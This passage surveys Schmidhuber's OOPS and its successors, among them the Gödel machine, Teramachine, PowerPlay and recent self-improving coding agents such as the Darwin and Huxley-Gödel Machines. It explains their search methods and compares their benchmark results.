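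The difference between listing moves and writing a program also mattered in a 2025 dispute about language models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, asked models to list every move and found that they began to fail at seven or eight disks, even when the prompt contained the algorithm. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the language model Claude Opus, blamed the length of the required answer. When Lawsen asked for a function that prints the moves, several models solved the 15-disk puzzle with high accuracy, though in only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks the first mistake came at around move 40 of 255, well before the models ran out of space. They had not allowed code because the standard program was probably in the training data. By 2026, the dispute had shifted to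 why models make mistakes when they carry out long procedures. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain the failures as an accumulation of small errors and see no need to assume a collapse of reasoning. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, still report abrupt failures on nine kinds of puzzle, in tests of models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both since superseded. It is no longer disputed that models can write the short program, but they have probably seen it many times, whereas OOPS had to find it by search.

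### Robots and physical limits

Next, *Bias-Optimal Incremental Learning of Control Sequences for Virtual Robots* (Schmidhuber, Zhumatiy and Gagliolo, 2004) applied OOPS to planning the movements of simulated robots, whose actions the search can undo. Robots raise a timing problem that Hanoi does not. An instruction such as "stretch the arm until it touches something" can take thousands of times longer than a calculation, and both count against the same time allowance.

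Schmidhuber expected faster hardware to make much of the hand-built bias unnecessary. He predicted that computers would become a billion times faster within thirty years, which would allow OOPS to learn to solve the 20-disk puzzle from scratch in about a day, using the same 73 instructions but no training tasks or manual boosts.

His estimate that a sun-sized computer could find 200 more bits of program but not 300 rests on a physical limit. A kilogram of matter can perform at most about $10^{51}$ operations per second, so the sun's mass allows about $2 \times 10^{81}$. If the program runs for $10^{20}$ steps, the 8-bias-optimal bound for 200 bits is

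$$8 \times 2^{200} \times 10^{20} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{81}$$

steps, or less than a second. Each further bit doubles the time, so 300 bits would take more than $10^{22}$ years. Adding more matter would help little, because the speed of light limits how quickly anyone could collect it.

On the same scale, where each bit halves the probability, the Hanoi solver comes to 33 bits with all the boosts and 43 without any. The three recursion tokens contain 33 simple instructions, which come to about 204 bits if all 73 tokens are equally likely. If OOPS had to write these definitions in a single search, the program would be at the limit of what Schmidhuber's sun-sized computer could find. Shorter definitions may exist, though, and suitable training tasks could let OOPS find the parts one at a time.

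## The Gödel machine and later self-improving programs

OOPS tests a program by running it. This takes too long when success is slow to check, and it cannot settle which action will turn out better. In Schmidhuber's example of the two boxes, the left box contains $100n$ francs on trial $n$ and the right box contains $2^n$, so the right box pays more from trial 10 on. Suppose an agent sees the contents of both boxes after each trial and always chooses the one that would have earned more in total so far. It stays with the left box through trial 12, and by then it has earned 3,868 francs less than if it had switched at trial 10.

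Schmidhuber outlined a way to use OOPS for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. The agent has two OOPS modules, a predictor and a planner. In each cycle, the predictor spends a fixed time looking for a program that forecasts the agent's observations and rewards better than the best forecaster so far. The planner then looks for a program whose actions would earn more reward according to that forecast, and the agent carries out the next action of the best plan. In the box example, the predictor would have to discover the rule $2^n$ by trial 10, and the planner would then choose the right box.

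OOPS can handle both modules' searches because a test can confirm what each one finds. But combining two near-optimal searches does not necessarily produce a near-optimal agent. The planner may find a plan that looks good only because the forecast is wrong. And if the agent sees only the box it opens, nothing in the outline ensures that it opens the right box while that box still gives less reward. In the 2002 preprint, Schmidhuber left open the question of whether such an agent could be proved near-bias-optimal. In the 2004 article, he wrote instead that the design is "not necessarily the best way" to spend limited time.

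### Replacing tests with proofs

A robot that has to maximise its reward over a lifetime cannot first try out a behaviour for a lifetime. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a machine that looks for a proof that a change will pay off. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements about their own provability. The Gödel machine's proofs are self-referential too, because they concern the program that is searching for them. It works as follows:

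1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which interacts with the world. A proof searcher runs alongside it.
2. The designer supplies axioms. They describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what each instruction costs, what the designer knows about the environment, what the initial software is, and which quantity, the utility, the machine should maximise.
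3. The proof searcher tests proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. A proof technique can add only axioms, facts read from the machine's memory and conclusions that follow by fixed rules, so it cannot write an invalid proof.
4. A proof technique also writes a proposed rewrite. This is a program that may replace any part of the machine's software, including the proof searcher.
5. If the proof ends with the theorem that running this rewrite is better than not running it, the machine runs it.

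The utility is typically the total reward that the machine can expect from the present time $t$ to the end of its life $T$:

$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right].$$

The theorem that the machine must prove before it switches then has the form

$$u(\text{switch at time } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at time } t_1).$$

The time $t_1$ lies slightly in the future, because checking the proof and preparing the switch also take time.

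The right-hand side includes the value of continuing to search, which may lead the machine to a better rewrite later. A proof of the theorem therefore shows that making this rewrite now is worth more than waiting for another one, which is why Schmidhuber calls it "globally optimal". Like bias-optimality, this is a limited claim. It is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial proof searcher, and a much better rewrite may exist that would have taken too long to find. The argument also assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false, and a machine with a false axiom about its surroundings could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

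### Where OOPS enters

Checking a proof takes little time even when finding it takes very long, so OOPS is suited to proof search. The search for the first useful proof is a Levin search, since there are no earlier solutions to reuse.

If the first rewrite leaves the proof searcher in place, OOPS can then take over the search and reuse successful proof techniques as it reuses other programs. Schmidhuber applies the factor of 8 to this search too, but the guarantee can cover only techniques that succeed no matter when they start, because they may read parts of the memory that keep changing. He called this use of OOPS "not essential", and a Gödel machine could start with a different proof searcher.

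OOPS and the Gödel machine both improve themselves, but in different senses. OOPS changes its search probabilities only temporarily, as in the Hanoi experiment, and keeps only programs that pass a test. Its outer procedure never changes.

A Gödel machine can permanently rewrite any of its software, including its utility function, provided the new function is better by the standard of the old one. The proof that justifies a rewrite must cover all its later consequences, including the further rewrites it makes possible. A bad change of probabilities wastes only some search time in OOPS, but after a bad rewrite a Gödel machine may have no working copy of its old software to restore.

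### Whether useful proofs are within reach

Gödel's results imply that some true statements have no proof in a given system of axioms, so a Gödel machine has to ignore some useful rewrites. Search time is a more practical obstacle. If proof techniques are built from 73 equally likely instructions, and the shortest useful technique has ten instructions and runs for 1,000 steps, a bias-optimal search takes about $4.3 \times 10^{21}$ steps, or roughly 90 million years on the PC that Schmidhuber used for the Hanoi experiment. The machine may later speed up its proof searcher, but only after the slow one has found a first proof.

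Schmidhuber replied that some useful proofs are short. Suppose the initial solver is Hutter's general reinforcement learner AIXI(*t*,*l*), which begins with an enormously long set-up phase that earns no reward. If the axioms imply that pressing a lever always brings a reward, a short proof shows that the machine should break off the set-up and start pressing. A proof also only has to show which of the two utilities is larger, without calculating either. For instance, it may be clear that doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is worth the few steps the change takes.

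The useful proofs in these examples are easy because the axioms already contain most of the relevant knowledge. Schmidhuber ended the article by asking which theorems a designer should add as axioms so that the machine does not have to prove them from scratch.

His other answer was that humans face the same limits: if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, "humans cannot do much either". This is less convincing, because people constantly adopt changes they cannot prove useful but that worked when someone tried them. A Gödel machine can do this only if its axioms let it turn the results of trials into a proof about expected reward.

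### Two descendants of OOPS

Özkural (2011), in *Teraflop-scale Incremental Machine Learning*, presented Teramachine, a system that "may also be viewed as an extension of OOPS". Teramachine builds programs from the grammar rules of the Scheme programming language. After each success, it raises the probabilities of the rules behind the solution and adds the whole solution to the grammar, along with abstract patterns from it and fragments that recur across solutions. Unlike OOPS, it keeps its changes to the probabilities for later problems, as Solomonoff had proposed.

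In one test, the system had to find the inverses of $x$, $1/x$ and $\sqrt{x}$, in that order, on 144 processor cores. Learning reduced the total time from 17.25 to 9.98 seconds. The first problem took about the same time with or without learning, because there was nothing yet to learn from. The time for the third fell from 9.57 to 4.28 seconds. This is evidence that experience carried over, though only across three closely related problems.

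Teramachine also brings back the tradeoff that OOPS had avoided. The newest solution receives half the probability set aside for stored solutions, so every older one loses half its share. Özkural argued that the theory still holds, because each update is in effect a change of programming language, and Levin search still has the optimal order of growth relative to the new language. That is correct, but it was equally true of Adaptive Levin Search and does not guarantee that the new language suits the next problem.

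PowerPlay addresses a different limitation, which is that OOPS depends on someone else to put its tasks in order. In *POWERPLAY*, Schmidhuber (2011) proposed searching for a new task and a change to the solver at the same time. The system accepts such a pair if it can show that the old solver fails on the new task, and that the changed solver succeeds on it and still handles every earlier task. One of his proposed implementations is based on OOPS and its existing source code.

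The search favours pairs that are quick to find and check. At first the new task may be as simple as copying the input. Once the solver can do that, copying no longer counts as new, so the search must find a different task. A new task can also be an old one with a tighter limit on time or memory, so the system can improve its efficiency as well as learn new skills.

Schmidhuber argued that a system that searches for tasks as well as solvers may make its next advance sooner, even though it has more to search for, because it can often choose an easy task. But easy steps need not lead towards any problem that people care about. Schmidhuber described it as a "biologically inspired hope", based on how children learn through play, that the growing set of skills would help with tasks from outside. The main result of the 2011 paper is the framework, with its guarantee that the solver forgets nothing.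 It left the experiments to separate papers.

### From proofs back to tests

The next systems named after the Gödel machine dropped its requirement for proofs. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible implementation of the original idea "remained elusive" until capable language-model agents arrived. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, the effect of giving a coding agent an extra testing tool depends on how its language model was trained, and nobody has axioms from which to derive that effect.

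The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore tests its changes. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then gives the new agent a coding test and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can edit code. The language model stays the same throughout.

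After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The system did worse without the archive, and also when the original agent wrote all the changes. The agents could not change the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents, so this system, like OOPS, has a fixed outer procedure.

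The archive also resembles the store of frozen programs, although it keeps mediocre agents as well as successful ones. Zhang and colleagues presented the system as an attempt to realise the Gödel machine, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, places it in the same line, so the resemblance does not make it a descendant of OOPS. The system does not use Levin search and has no guarantee about time. A language model proposes the changes, so its training plays the role that the initial probabilities have in OOPS.

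The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that a better coder is also better at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, first released in October 2025, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) found that these abilities are only weakly related. Their system scores an agent by the pooled test results of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its three offspring pass 4 of 10 each, while agent B passes 5 and its three offspring pass 7 each. A scores higher itself, but the pooled pass rates are 45% for A's family and 65% for B's, so the system is more likely to continue from B.

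The table compares the best agents each method found when all the methods started from the same agent and had 800 test evaluations. SICA is another coding agent that edits itself.

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
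| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine beats the Darwin Gödel Machine by two tasks out of 60. Its saving in computing time is more substantial, though part of that comes from running tests and modifications in parallel. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, it raised the score of an agent based on GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%, higher than any human-designed agent on the leaderboard had scored with that model.

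Wang and colleagues also proved a link to the original Gödel machine. Knowing the expected quality of each agent's best descendant would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The theorem assumes that proofs use no resources, that only the final agent matters and that tests are repeatable. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine for a single life in which tests are not repeatable and proof search takes time, so the theorem's setting is much closer to that of OOPS. Their actual system also has only an estimate of the expected quality that the theorem assumes is known. The paper cites the Gödel machine and the 1997 article on Adaptive Levin Search, the latter for its method of undoing unhelpful changes, but not OOPS.

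Several successors followed in 2026. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) lets agents share experience, and *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) adds "comparative evolution". *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets agents edit the part of the Darwin Gödel Machine that determines what an agent should improve. Human programmers had written this part for coding tasks, and the agents could not change it. Making it editable lets the system work on other kinds of task.

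The new system did about as well as its predecessor on Polyglot. Its score for predicting which papers a conference would accept rose from 0 to 0.71, while the original Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at 0. The new system started at 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning to format them correctly. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers adapted to the task by hand reached 0.59, and the difference from 0.71 was not statistically significant.

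The researchers then took agents that had evolved on paper review and robot training and had them build graders for mathematical proofs, a new task. These agents produced much better graders within 50 rounds, while the initial agent typically made no progress. OOPS similarly used its solver for the 1s and 2s to speed up the search for a Hanoi program, but here the improved search method itself carried over to a new task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". In their main experiments, the agents could not change how the system chose parents or scored the results.
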